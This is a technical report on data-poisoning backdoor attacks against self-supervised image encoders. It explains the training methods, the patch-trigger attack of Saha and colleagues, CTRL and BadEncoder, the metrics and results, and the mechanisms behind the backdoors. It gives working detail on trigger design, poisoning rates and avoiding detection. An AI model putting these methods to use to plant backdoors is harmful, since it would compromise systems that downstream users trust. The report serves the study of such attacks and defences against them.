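# Data poisoning of self-supervised vision encoders trained on unlabeled images

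## How image encoders are trained without labels and how a backdoor is measured

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a vector of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, called features. Classifiers, search tools and object detectors then work from the features instead of the pixels. In self-supervised learning, the training signal comes from the images themselves, so nobody has to label them. In a data poisoning attack, the attacker publishes altered images where the people building the training set are likely to collect them, but cannot tamper with the encoder or the computers that train it. If the attack works, the trained encoder has a backdoor. It handles ordinary images normally, but it gives any image containing a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger, features like those of a category the attacker also chose, called the target category.

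The collections are now far too large for anyone to look through. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder from Meta that learned mostly from web images. An automatic procedure selected 1.689 billion of them from about 17 billion public Instagram images. According to Meta's *Introducing DINOv3*, the first encoder in the line used 1 million images and the second used 142 million. *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark for ultrasound images, still includes DINOv3 as a strong general-purpose baseline.

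One team downloads 130,000 unlabeled photographs and trains an encoder $f$ on them, a stage known as pretraining. For each image $x$, the encoder outputs a feature vector $h = f(x)$, which has 2,048 entries if the network is a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. A second team wants a classifier for 100 categories, one of which is the Rottweiler, but has labels for only a few thousand pictures. It runs those pictures through the encoder, keeps the encoder's weights fixed, and fits one weight vector $w_c$ and one constant $b_c$ for each category $c$. The resulting classifier, called a linear probe, assigns a new picture to the category with the highest score $w_c \cdot h + b_c$. Researchers use linear probes to compare encoders because the probe is so simple that its accuracy mostly reflects the quality of the features.

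The second team can end up with a backdoored classifier even if its labels are correct, because the probe's only input is $h$. If a teapot with the trigger on it gets roughly the same $h$ as a Rottweiler, the probe will classify it as a Rottweiler.

### Views, positive pairs and the contrastive loss

Training an encoder without labels requires a task whose correct answers can be derived from the images. The usual task is matching, in which the encoder learns to produce similar features for two randomly altered copies of the same photograph. Each altered copy is called a view, and two views of the same photograph form a positive pair.

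*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) sets out a recipe for making views, which many later methods copy with small changes. Its method, SimCLR, crops a random rectangle with between 8% and 100% of the image's area, resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels, and mirrors it left to right half the time. It then randomly shifts the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue (color jitter) with probability 0.8 and converts the image to grayscale with probability 0.2. It also applies a Gaussian blur of random strength to half of the views.

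Color changes matter because crops of one photograph tend to have similar colors, so without these changes a network can match crops by color histogram and learn little about what the photograph shows. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a set of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Raising the color distortion from an eighth of its default strength to the full setting increased linear-probe accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%, and adding blur increased it to 64.5%. Training rewards any feature that both views share, even one unrelated to the object, and augmentations remove only the shortcuts that their designers anticipated, so a backdoor trigger that survives augmentation can also become a shortcut.

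Matching alone also has a useless solution. An encoder that outputs the same vector for every image matches every pair perfectly, a failure that researchers call collapse. Contrastive methods prevent it by pushing the views of different photographs apart at the same time. For a positive pair of views $i$ and $j$, SimCLR minimizes

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

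The projection head $g$, a small extra network used only during training, maps the features $h_i$ to the vector $z_i = g(h_i)$. The function $\mathrm{sim}(u,v) = u \cdot v / (\|u\|\|v\|)$ is the cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive constant. The index $k$ runs over all $2N$ views from a batch of $N$ photographs, except view $i$. The $2(N-1)$ views of the other photographs are the negatives.

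As a made-up example, let $\tau = 0.5$, and suppose the positive pair has similarity 0.9 and two negatives have similarity 0.1 each. The fraction is then about 0.71 and the loss 0.34. If one negative's similarity rises to 0.9, the fraction drops to 0.45 and the loss rises to 0.79, although the positive pair is as close as before. Training lowers the loss both by pulling the positive pair together and by pushing the negatives away. A lower temperature concentrates the pushing on the nearest negatives.

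SimCLR takes its negatives from the current batch, so more negatives require a bigger batch. A batch of 8,192 photographs gives 16,382 negatives per pair but needs a lot of hardware. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) had already introduced MoCo, a method that avoids the need for such large batches. MoCo keeps a queue of vectors from earlier batches and uses those as negatives, so the batch can stay at 256 while the queue holds tens of thousands of entries. The queued vectors come from earlier versions of a changing network, so MoCo computes them with a second encoder that changes slowly. After each step, this encoder's weights become 0.999 times their old value plus 0.001 times those of the main encoder. The loss has the same form as SimCLR's.

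*Improved Baselines with Momentum Contrastive Learning* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2020) added SimCLR's blur and a deeper projection head to MoCo. The result, MoCo v2, is the version that most poisoning experiments use. After 200 passes over ImageNet with a batch size of 256, it reached 67.5% accuracy. SimCLR reached 61.9% with the same batch size and 66.6% with a batch size of 8,192.

### Alignment and uniformity

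Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, gave names to the two forces. Scale each output vector to length one, so that every image $x$ becomes a point $v(x)$ on a sphere. Alignment means that positive pairs land close together. Uniformity means that the points as a whole spread evenly over the sphere. Both have a simple measure, and lower is better for each:

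$$L_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|v(x) - v(x^+)\|^{\alpha}, \qquad L_{\text{uniform}} = \log \mathbb{E}\, e^{-t\|v(x) - v(y)\|^2}$$

Here $x$ and $x^+$ are a positive pair, $x$ and $y$ in the second formula are independent draws from the data, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such draws, and $\alpha$ and $t$ are positive constants.

The names are more than a metaphor, because Wang and Isola proved that the contrastive loss separates into these two parts. As the number of negatives $M$ grows, the loss minus $\log M$ approaches

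$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,[v(x)\cdot v(x^+)] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_x \log \mathbb{E}_y\, e^{v(x)\cdot v(y)/\tau}$$

The first term is smallest exactly when every positive pair coincides. A perfectly even spread minimizes the second, provided that some encoder can achieve one. No encoder can achieve both on a finite collection, because perfect alignment would put all views of a photograph on a single point, and finitely many points cannot cover a sphere evenly. In practice, training reaches a compromise between the two, and it treats poisoned photographs the same as clean ones.

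### Encoders trained without negatives

Encoders can also be trained without negatives. *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) introduced BYOL, which uses an online network and a target network. The online network processes one view, and an extra module $q$, the predictor, uses its output $z$ to predict the vector $z'$ that the target network gives for the other view. The loss is $2 - 2\,\mathrm{sim}(q(z), z')$. Gradient descent changes only the online network, and the target network's weights are a slow moving average of the online network's weights. The method grew out of an experiment in which a network trained to predict the outputs of a fixed, random network reached 18.8% in a linear probe, although the random network itself reached only 1.4%. Repeating this step can therefore improve the targets. Collapse is still a possible solution of this loss, but Grill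 and colleagues did not see it in their experiments. They hypothesize that it is unstable because a predictor that receives a constant cannot predict better than one that receives information about the image.

Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, dropped the moving average too. In their method, SimSiam, one encoder processes both views and the loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sim}(p_1, \mathrm{sg}(z_2)) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sim}(p_2, \mathrm{sg}(z_1))$$

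where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the outputs for the two views, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are what the predictor makes of them, and $\mathrm{sg}$ (stop-gradient) tells the training procedure to treat a vector as a constant. That small operation carries a lot of weight. With it, SimSiam reached 67.7% on ImageNet. Without it, the encoder collapsed almost at once and the probe scored 0.1%, which is the rate of guessing among 1,000 categories. Taking out the predictor had the same effect.

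It is less clear why this works. Chen and He proposed that the procedure implicitly alternates between two optimization problems. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) proposes instead that part of the gradient removes the component shared by all the vectors. In *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (2024), Sun, Zhang and colleagues treat whatever prevents collapse as the method's form of uniformity. This lets them discuss BYOL and SimSiam in the same terms as SimCLR, though Wang and Isola's theorem covers only the contrastive loss.

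Self-distillation also uses a pair of networks, a student and a teacher. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, in which each network takes a view of an image and outputs probabilities over $K$ slots that have no preset meaning. The student learns to match the teacher's distribution by minimizing the cross-entropy $-\sum_{s=1}^{K} P_t^{(s)} \log P_s^{(s)}$, where $P_t^{(s)}$ and $P_s^{(s)}$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for slot $s$. The teacher receives only two large crops, each typically more than half of the image, while the student also receives several small ones, so it has to infer the whole from a part. The teacher's weights are again a moving average of the student's. Two adjustments to the teacher's output keep DINO from collapsing. Centering subtracts a running average of that output, which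 keeps one slot from dominating but on its own would favor a uniform distribution. Sharpening counteracts this by using a low temperature to concentrate the probability in fewer slots.

Masked-image reconstruction trains an encoder without matching positive pairs. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cuts each image into 196 square patches, hides a random 75% of them, and runs the encoder on the remaining 49. A small decoder then predicts the missing pixels, and the loss is the mean squared error on the hidden patches only. This method, MAE, barely depends on augmentation. Random cropping is enough, and adding color jitter lowered linear-probe accuracy slightly, from 73.5% to 71.9%. A linear probe also understates how useful the encoder is, since the same encoder reached 84.9% after fine-tuning, in which the second team adjusts the encoder's weights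 as well.

Current large encoders combine these losses. In its first training phase, DINOv3 adds up a DINO loss, a loss for predicting the features of masked patches, and a lightly weighted term that spreads the features of a batch apart. How easily a backdoor gets in varies with the kind of loss and has to be measured experimentally.

### Planting a backdoor without labels

In supervised learning, an attacker can easily plant a backdoor by pasting the trigger on pictures of teapots, labeling them "Rottweiler", and adding them to the training set. The false label connects the trigger to the category. Unlabeled images have no labels to falsify. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the attacker then controls neither the annotations nor the loss function. The attacker can only change the content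 of the images, and has to arrange pixels so that the victim's own training gives the trigger and the target category similar features. In practice this starts with reference images, which are pictures of the target category that anyone can gather from the web. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021), the first paper to poison unlabeled images in this way, simply pasted a patch on the reference images.

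Datasets that pair images with captions differ from datasets of images alone because an attacker who writes a caption has something close to a label. Dai and colleagues therefore exclude attacks on captioned datasets from their comparison.

Another group of attacks assumes a much more powerful attacker. In *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021), the attacker retrains a finished, clean encoder and offers the result for download. The attacker writes the loss, one part of which makes images with the trigger produce features similar to those of the reference images, while another part preserves the features of clean images. This control makes the attack very effective. In one test, a traffic-sign classifier built on an encoder pretrained on small everyday photographs gave the attacker's chosen label for 99% of images with the trigger. But the attack only works if the victim takes an encoder from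 an untrustworthy source, whereas poisoned data can also affect people who train their own encoder or get one from a company they have reason to trust. The rest of this report covers attackers who can only add images and don't control the training.

### Measuring the attack

Most experiments use three small collections. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny pictures in 10 and 100 categories, respectively. ImageNet-100 contains photographs at ordinary resolution from 100 randomly chosen categories of ImageNet's 1,000. It has about 130,000 photographs, like the running example, but the exact count depends on which categories a research group drew.

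| Collection | Training images | Test images | Categories | Image size | 1% of training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 32 × 32 | 500 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 32 × 32 | 500 |
| ImageNet-100 | about 130,000 | 5,000 | 100 | varies, usually cropped to 224 × 224 | about 1,300 |

The poisoning rate is the share of all training images that are poisoned. Saha and colleagues used a rate of 0.5% on ImageNet-100, and Sun and colleagues used 1%. ImageNet-100 has 100 categories of about 1,300 training images each, so 0.5% equals about half a category and 1% about a whole one. For comparison, 0.5% of DINOv3's 1,689 million web images would be more than eight million.

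Clean accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on test images without the trigger. A noticeable drop invites suspicion, so attackers try to avoid one, and in most experiments they succeed. With SimCLR on ImageNet-100, Sun and colleagues measured 71.6% for an unpoisoned encoder and 71.3% for one poisoned by their attack.

Attack success rate is the share of test images carrying the trigger that the classifier assigns to the target category. Even with unpoisoned encoders, Sun and colleagues measured a baseline rate of about 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 1% on the other two datasets. This would be expected if the test images included the target category's own, which make up a tenth of CIFAR-10's test set. In the same experiments, the patch attack of Saha and colleagues against SimSiam scored 12.9% on CIFAR-10, only slightly above this baseline, and 13.1% on ImageNet-100, about thirteen times the baseline.

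Saha and colleagues instead report the number of false positives, which are test images from other categories that the classifier wrongly assigns to the target category. In one of their trials, with MoCo v2 and Rottweiler as the target category, the poisoned encoder led to 458 false positives on images with the trigger, compared with 25 for an unpoisoned encoder on the same images. ImageNet-100 has 4,950 test images that are not Rottweilers, so 458 false positives is an attack success rate of roughly 9%.

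Accuracy on images with the trigger is a less reliable measure of a backdoor because it can drop even when the encoder isn't poisoned. In the same trial, adding the trigger lowered an unpoisoned BYOL encoder's accuracy from 60.0% to 52.8%, presumably because the patch covers part of the image.

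## Pasting a patch on images of one category

The simplest attack on unlabeled images adds a small colored square to photographs of one category. The backdoor forms when the victim trains an encoder on data that includes them. Saha and colleagues released the attack in 2021 and published it with many more experiments at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2022. Later papers use it as a baseline under the name SSL-Backdoor.

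### The attack step by step

For example, an attacker targeting the Rottweiler category in ImageNet-100 first picks a trigger. Saha and colleagues chose from ten triggers taken from earlier work on supervised backdoors. Each is a 4 by 4 grid of random colors, enlarged into a blurry square of 50 by 50 pixels, which covers about 5% of a 224 by 224 pixel image.

The attacker then pastes the square on half of the Rottweiler photographs, about 650 of 1,300, at a random place in each. This gives the poisoning rate of 0.5%. The other Rottweiler photographs and those of the other 99 categories stay clean. *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2023) describes generating poisoned images the same way, with a margin of 25% of the image's width or height between the square and the edges. The margin probably helps the attack, because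 a random crop is more likely to contain a square near the middle than one in a corner.

Next, the victim pretrains an encoder on the whole collection. The attacker doesn't need to know the network, the loss or the training settings. Saha and colleagues used a ResNet-18, which is smaller than the ResNet-50, and trained it for 200 passes over the data. Training with MoCo v2 took about 12 hours on two consumer graphics cards, which was short enough for them to repeat the attack with many triggers.

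After pretraining, the victim fits a linear probe on correctly labeled photographs without the square. In the main experiments, these make up 1% of the ImageNet-100 training set, or about 13 per category. Saha and colleagues made sure that none of them was the original of a poisoned image.

Finally, the attacker shows the model an image containing the square. To simulate this, Saha and colleagues pasted the square at a random place on each of the 5,000 test images and counted the false positives.

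### Why the poisoned images need no false labels

In supervised learning, pasting a colored square on photos of Rottweilers would mostly fail as an attack if the photos were still labeled correctly. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, tried putting a trigger only on correctly labeled images of the target category, and the trigger had little effect on most of the resulting classifiers. Even with 25% poisoning, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one target category. Turner and colleagues found this unsurprising, because learning the trigger does little to improve a classifier that can already get the label right from the animal. The standard supervised attack avoids this problem by giving the images false labels, which only the trigger can predict.

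An encoder trained without labels instead learns to match two views of a photograph, and a square that looks almost the same in both views helps with that, even when the dog is easy to recognize. Saha and colleagues hypothesize that the encoder therefore becomes very good at detecting the square. Since the square appears only on Rottweilers, the encoder also comes to treat it as part of the usual context of a Rottweiler. The victim later adds the name "Rottweiler" by training the probe on correct labels.

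This account does not explain how matching views links the square to the dog. Saha and colleagues first attributed the link to pairs in which only one view shows the square, but they dropped that explanation after a control experiment.

The poisoned images are also harder to find because they really do show the chosen category. Turner and colleagues studied a labeled training set of 50,000 images, 100 of which were poisoned and falsely labeled. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean examples and used it to rank the 50,000 images by how badly each label fitted its picture. About 20 of the poisoned images were among the 300 worst fits. This check requires labels, so it can't be run on an unlabeled collection. An inspector there would have to notice the square itself, which appears in one of every 200 images.

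### Results on ImageNet-100

Saha and colleagues ran the attack on ten pairs of a target category and a trigger. They used MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF (mean shift). MSF extends BYOL by pulling a view towards both the other view of the same photograph and that other view's nearest neighbors in feature space. The table gives the number of false positives on images with the trigger, out of a possible 4,950.

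| Target category | MoCo v2 | BYOL | MSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rottweiler | 458 | 966 | 14 |
| Tabby cat | 1,480 | 1,869 | 35 |
| Ambulance | 103 | 916 | 2,520 |
| Pickup truck | 96 | 378 | 334 |
| Laptop | 525 | 1,823 | 1,321 |
| Goose | 352 | 2,635 | 607 |
| Pirate ship | 466 | 1,045 | 1,435 |
| Gas mask | 235 | 3,682 | 1,309 |
| Vacuum cleaner | 243 | 289 | 624 |
| American lobster | 653 | 820 | 103 |
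| **Average, poisoned encoders** | 461 | 1,442 | 830 |
| **Average, unpoisoned encoders** | 23 | 15 | 13 |

Dividing the averages by 4,950 gives attack success rates of 9.3% for MoCo v2, 29.1% for BYOL and 16.8% for MSF. The rates for unpoisoned encoders are all below 0.5%, so the poisoning does create a backdoor, though the square usually fails to trigger it. An ordinary test would not reveal the attack, because average clean accuracy was slightly higher with the poisoned encoders than with the clean ones for all three methods (50.1% against 49.9% for MoCo v2, for example). The attack had little effect on encoders trained on tasks other than matching views.

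Results varied widely around the averages. With BYOL and the gas mask, the attack success rate was 74%. With MSF and the Rottweiler, the attack had no effect, and the poisoned encoder produced 14 false positives, compared with 15 for an unpoisoned one. Which pairs were easiest to attack also depended on the training method. The ambulance gave the second-weakest result with MoCo v2 and the strongest with MSF.

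The cause of the spread is unclear. Each category had its own trigger, so a weak result could be due to the category, the trigger's color pattern, or luck in a single training run. Ten pairs are also few to average when individual results differ by a factor of ten or more, so small differences between methods or papers shouldn't be taken too seriously.

More labels do not protect the victim. When Saha and colleagues trained the probe on 10% of the labels instead of 1%, its clean accuracy rose by about 11 points for MoCo v2, but the average number of false positives also rose, to 606 for MoCo v2, 1,872 for BYOL and 1,491 for MSF. With goose as the target category, false positives for MSF rose from 607 to 3,379. There were exceptions, such as ambulance with BYOL, where they fell from 916 to 429. On the whole, though, a probe that recognizes the target category's features better also detects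 them more often in images with the trigger. This makes sense if the backdoor is in the encoder, because clean labels only make the probe better at classifying the encoder's features.

Saha and colleagues also plotted the encoder's features for 500 clean test images from ten categories and 50 images carrying the trigger. They used t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions and tries to keep close neighbors close. The 50 images are scattered across the plot when the MoCo v2 encoder is unpoisoned, but lie close to the target category when it is poisoned. This agrees with the counts but is weaker evidence, because distances in t-SNE plots are unreliable.

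Other groups got quite different results with the same attack. At the same poisoning rate, Tejankar and colleagues measured average success rates of 14.2% for MoCo v2 and 42.0% for BYOL. Dai and colleagues found almost no effect on ImageNet-100. On CIFAR-10, where they poisoned 1% of the images, they measured success rates between 13% and 39%.

### Fewer poisoned images

Saha and colleagues varied the poisoning rate with MoCo v2. At 1%, when every Rottweiler in the collection has the square on it, the attack produced 1,683 false positives on average, a success rate of 34%. Halving the rate to 0.5% cut the count by almost three quarters, to 461. The count kept falling at 0.2% and 0.1%, and at 0.05%, or about 65 images, it was almost the same as for an unpoisoned encoder.

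The 2021 version of the paper shows a similar drop in a somewhat different setup, with five pairs and a probe trained on all the labels. Saha and colleagues counted an average of 2,383 false positives for MoCo v2 when they poisoned the whole category and 571 when they poisoned half of it. For BYOL, they tested only whole-category poisoning, and the five counts average 3,292. (The paper prints 2,463, which is the mean of just three of them.) In all ten whole-category runs, five for each method, the target category had more false positives than any other.

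Saha and colleagues suggest that a few hundred poisoned images might be enough even in a much larger collection with many more images per category, where the poisoning rate would be tiny. The sweep can't confirm that the attack depends on the number of poisoned images rather than their share of the collection. Lowering the rate from 1% to 0.5% reduces the number of poisoned Rottweilers, but it also leaves 650 clean ones from which the encoder can learn what a Rottweiler looks like without the square. In a web-scale collection, the clean Rottweilers would greatly outnumber the poisoned ones.

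### A collection with 1,000 categories

The full ImageNet, often called ImageNet-1k, has ten times as many categories, so poisoning every Rottweiler image in it gives a rate of only 0.1%. When Saha and colleagues did this with MoCo v2, false positives on images with the trigger rose about twentyfold, from 52 to 1,013, while clean accuracy fell from 30.0% to 29.7%. The test set has 50,000 images, so the success rate was still about 2%.

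That figure understates the damage, because many of the errors were in similar categories. The five categories with the most false positives were all dog breeds: the Doberman, the Staffordshire bullterrier, the schipperke, the EntleBucher and the Rottweiler. If Saha and colleagues list them in descending order, each of the other four received at least as many false positives as the Rottweiler, and the five together would account for more than 5,000 errors, a tenth of the test set. The encoder had apparently associated the square with something like "dark, stocky dog", and a probe trained on 13 labeled examples per category split the images with the square among the breeds.

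An attacker can also target a broad group from the start. Saha and colleagues picked ten kinds of cat, from Persian and Siamese cats to the lynx, the tiger and the jaguar, and poisoned a tenth of the photographs of each, or about 130 images per category. The overall poisoning rate was again 0.1%. Five of the ten categories with the most false positives were cats, led by the Egyptian cat with 1,538, the tabby with 608 and the tiger cat with 561. Random guessing would give about 50 per category.

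I think this experiment is a better guide to a realistic attack than the authors' Rottweiler run, because nine out of ten photographs in every cat category stayed clean.

### Patches on every category

If the attack depends on the square appearing with only one kind of object, spreading it over all categories should weaken it. Saha and colleagues tested this with an untargeted attack, which aims only to lower accuracy on images containing the square. They pasted the square on a random 5% of the ImageNet-100 training images (about 6,500) and pretrained an encoder with MoCo v2.

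Accuracy on images with the trigger fell from 46.6% to 41.7%, averaged over five triggers. The targeted attack at 0.5% caused nearly the same drop with a tenth as many poisoned images, and at 1% it reduced accuracy to 31.8%. Saha and colleagues conclude that the encoder can't associate the square strongly with any one category when the square appears on images of every category.

One of the five triggers caused a drop of almost 16 points, which accounts for most of the average drop, while another caused none. These experiments had no target category, so part of the spread in the targeted experiments probably comes from the color patterns themselves, unless chance differences between training runs are very large.

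### What the attacker must already have

The attacker needs no knowledge of the victim's training, but does need several hundred photographs of the target category. *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes this as one of the attack's main weaknesses, because collecting that many takes substantial manual work. Several hundred photographs of Rottweilers are easy enough to find, but there may not be that many of a particular person's face or a rare product.

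Saha and colleagues also gave their attacker an advantage by poisoning photographs already in the collection. The attacker in effect controlled half or all of its Rottweiler images, whereas someone who posts images on the web can only add to what is already there.

The target category must be one that the victim's classifier will use, but the collection need not contain it beforehand. Tejankar and colleagues took 700 pictures of one dish from Food101, a set of photographs of 101 kinds of food, pasted the trigger on them and added them to ImageNet-100. They pretrained with BYOL and then fitted a probe for the 101 dishes. False positives rose from 28 to 3,127 out of about 5,000, a success rate of roughly 63%. In the ordinary setup, BYOL with about 650 poisoned images gave 42%, though the comparison is loose because the test sets differ. The poisoned pictures were probably almost the only ones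 of that dish in the collection, an advantage that an attacker would also have by choosing a rare category.

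## Why matching two views of an image teaches the encoder the trigger

For the backdoor to form, the encoder has to start responding to the trigger during training. It also has to produce Rottweiler-like features for a teapot with the trigger, even though it was never trained on such an image. Researchers have offered three explanations. One is that the trigger makes views easy to match and becomes part of the category's usual context. Another relies on pairs in which one view shows the trigger and the other shows the dog. A third is that the features of the trigger and the dog merge because every poisoned image contains both.

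### The trigger as an easy feature

One random crop of a Rottweiler photograph may show the head and another a hind leg, which are harder to match than two copies of the colored square. Saha and colleagues hypothesize, based on earlier work with unpoisoned images, that the encoder learns to detect the square for this reason.

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, built datasets in which an easy feature competes with the content of the picture. In one, they added channels to each image's red, green and blue and filled them with a random number in binary. Augmentation did not change the added channels, so both views of an image had the same number. A few bits were enough to stop the encoder from learning anything useful about the picture. Changing the contrastive loss or the batch size, or using a MoCo-style memory, did not help, and BYOL had the same problem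 in preliminary tests. A variational autoencoder, which learns by compressing and reconstructing images, was barely affected.

The random numbers in this dataset varied from image to image, so they could identify the matching view, whereas all poisoned images carry the same trigger. In another dataset, Chen, Luo and Li overlaid handwritten digits on ImageNet photographs and varied the number of distinct digits. With more distinct digits, SimCLR learned the digits better and the photographs worse. The same digit on every photograph would be useless for matching, but the trigger is useful because it is rare. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, an encoder that finds the trigger in one view can rule out 99.5% of the other photographs as the match.

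The square does not help to tell one poisoned image from another, however. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, proved a result about this situation. Suppose that a positive pair and all its negatives have the same value of some feature. If the features are independent and evenly distributed, and the number of negatives is unlimited, then any encoder that minimizes the contrastive loss on such comparisons ignores the shared feature. Training only on poisoned images would therefore discourage the encoder from using the square. In a real collection most of the negatives are clean, so the square helps in most comparisons, but the encoder still needs the rest of the picture for the others. (The theorem applies only loosely here, because the square is not independent of the category.)

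Measurements of the training loss support this more modest version of the hypothesis. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) tracked the loss on poisoned and clean images separately. In supervised training, the loss on poisoned images fell much faster, in some cases almost to zero within the first few passes over the data. In contrastive training, it fell at about the same pace as the loss on clean images. If detecting the trigger were enough to solve the matching task, the loss on poisoned images should have fallen faster there too.

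The size of a feature also affects how well the encoder learns it. Chen, Luo and Li put two digits on a canvas of 112 by 112 pixels, kept one at 20 by 20 pixels and enlarged the other. When the larger digit reached 80 by 80, SimCLR's accuracy on the small one fell from 98.7% to 20.3%, close to the 16.5% of an untrained network. Supervised training kept it at 99%. The square in the patch attack covers only about 5% of the image, so if only size mattered, the encoder should learn the dog rather than the square. The square's advantage has to come from its fixed appearance.

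Researchers have tested two predictions of the hypothesis. One is that the attack should be weak against encoders that don't learn by matching views. Saha and colleagues tried it on Jigsaw, which learns to put shuffled pieces of an image in order, and RotNet, which learns to tell how far an image has been rotated. The poisoned encoders produced 58 and 63 false positives on average, against 461 for MoCo v2. This is weak support, because both encoders had a clean accuracy of only about 20% and may have been too poor to link the trigger to the target category.

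The other prediction is that the trigger has to survive augmentation in both views. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2022) compared a patch at a random position with one fixed in the lower right corner, where crops often cut it off. On CIFAR-10, the random patch reached attack success rates between 33% and 53%, depending on the pretraining method. The corner patch reached about 11%, roughly the rate for an unpoisoned encoder.

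### When only one view shows the trigger

Random cropping also produces pairs in which only one view contains the trigger. These pairs may create the link between the trigger and the dog, since training pulls the view with the trigger towards a view of the dog. Sun and colleagues describe the attack this way, with the trigger in one view and the features of the target category in the other.

Saha and colleagues tested the idea by giving one of MoCo v2's two branches, chosen at random, a view of the poisoned photograph and the other a view of the clean original, so that the square could never appear in both views. In a further experiment, they kept this arrangement but also added the square to another 0.5% of the images, drawn from all categories, and gave both branches the poisoned version of these. They intended this to teach the encoder to recognize the square without tying it to one category.

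| Training of MoCo v2 | Average false positives on images with the trigger |
|---|---|
| No poisoned images | 23 |
| Ordinary attack | 461 |
| Square in one view only | 52 |
| Square in one view only, plus random images with the square in both views | 47 |

Restricting the trigger square to one view removed more than 90% of the attack's effect, probably because the view with the square usually also shows part of the dog. The encoder can then match the two views while ignoring the square, just as it learns to ignore augmentations such as a color change in only one view.

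*Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024) tested faint triggers that work on supervised classifiers against self-supervised encoders, with the attacker in control of the training. The attacks failed, and the paper attributes this to the triggers' similarity to the changes that augmentation makes. Contrastive training teaches an encoder to disregard such changes, so a good trigger has to survive the augmentations without resembling them.

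If each view independently shows the trigger with probability $p$, both views show it with probability $p^2$ and exactly one does with probability $2p(1-p)$. For $p = 0.3$, that is 9% of pairs against 42%, so most of the pairs that contain the trigger train the encoder to ignore it. Pairs with the trigger in both views outnumber pairs with it in only one when $p$ is above $2/3$.

CTRL, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2022, is well above that point. Its trigger is a faint periodic color pattern across the whole image, so cropping can't remove it. Converting a view to grayscale does remove it, and augmentation does this to a fifth of the views. The trigger therefore appears in both views of about 64% of pairs and in exactly one view of 32%. In Li and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, CTRL succeeded in 62% to 85% of cases, more often than the patch with each of the three pretraining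 methods.

The control experiment tested only split pairs in which the view with the trigger could also show the dog. If that view shows no dog, the encoder can no longer match the two views by ignoring the trigger, and attacks with composite images succeed by forcing pairs of this kind. The ordinary attack might also need both kinds of pairs, some to teach the encoder to detect the square and some to link it to the dog. The last row of the table is not a clean test of this combination, because the square appeared on every category there, which would weaken any link to Rottweilers.

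### Deriving the link from the loss

"Co-occurrence" describes what is in the training images but doesn't explain how the loss turns it into similar features. Li and colleagues tried to derive that step. Let $x$ be a clean image of the target category, $r$ the trigger, and $x_*$ the poisoned image made from them. They assume that the encoder mixes the two linearly:

$$f(x_*) = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,f(r)$$

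Here $f(x)$ and $f(r)$ have length one, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the trigger's share of the features. A plus sign marks a second view. The similarity of a positive pair is then

$$f(x_*)\cdot f(x_*^+) = (1-\alpha)^2 f(x)\cdot f(x^+) + \alpha^2 f(r)\cdot f(r^+) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\left[f(x)\cdot f(r^+) + f(r)\cdot f(x^+)\right]$$

The first term compares the dog with itself and the second compares the trigger with itself. The last, the cross term, compares the dog with the trigger. Training pushes the sum towards 1. For $\alpha = 0.5$, the first two terms can contribute at most 0.25 each, so the sum cannot exceed 0.5 unless the features of the dog and the trigger become similar. Li and colleagues call this overlap "entanglement".

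To turn this into a bound, suppose that training has brought the similarity of every positive pair to at least $1-\epsilon$. Setting the first two similarities to their maximum of 1 gives

$$f(x)\cdot f(r) \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{\epsilon}{2\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

Now put the trigger on a teapot $\tilde{x}$. Its features are $(1-\alpha)f(\tilde{x}) + \alpha f(r)$ under the same assumption. Uniformity makes the features of different images roughly perpendicular on average, so the teapot's own part contributes about zero to the similarity with a Rottweiler. Only the trigger's part is left:

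$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(\tilde{x}_*)\cdot f(x)\right] \;\geq\; \alpha - \frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

The table works this out for $\epsilon = 0.1$.

| Trigger's share $\alpha$ | Minimum similarity of trigger and Rottweiler | Minimum average similarity of teapot with trigger and Rottweiler |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
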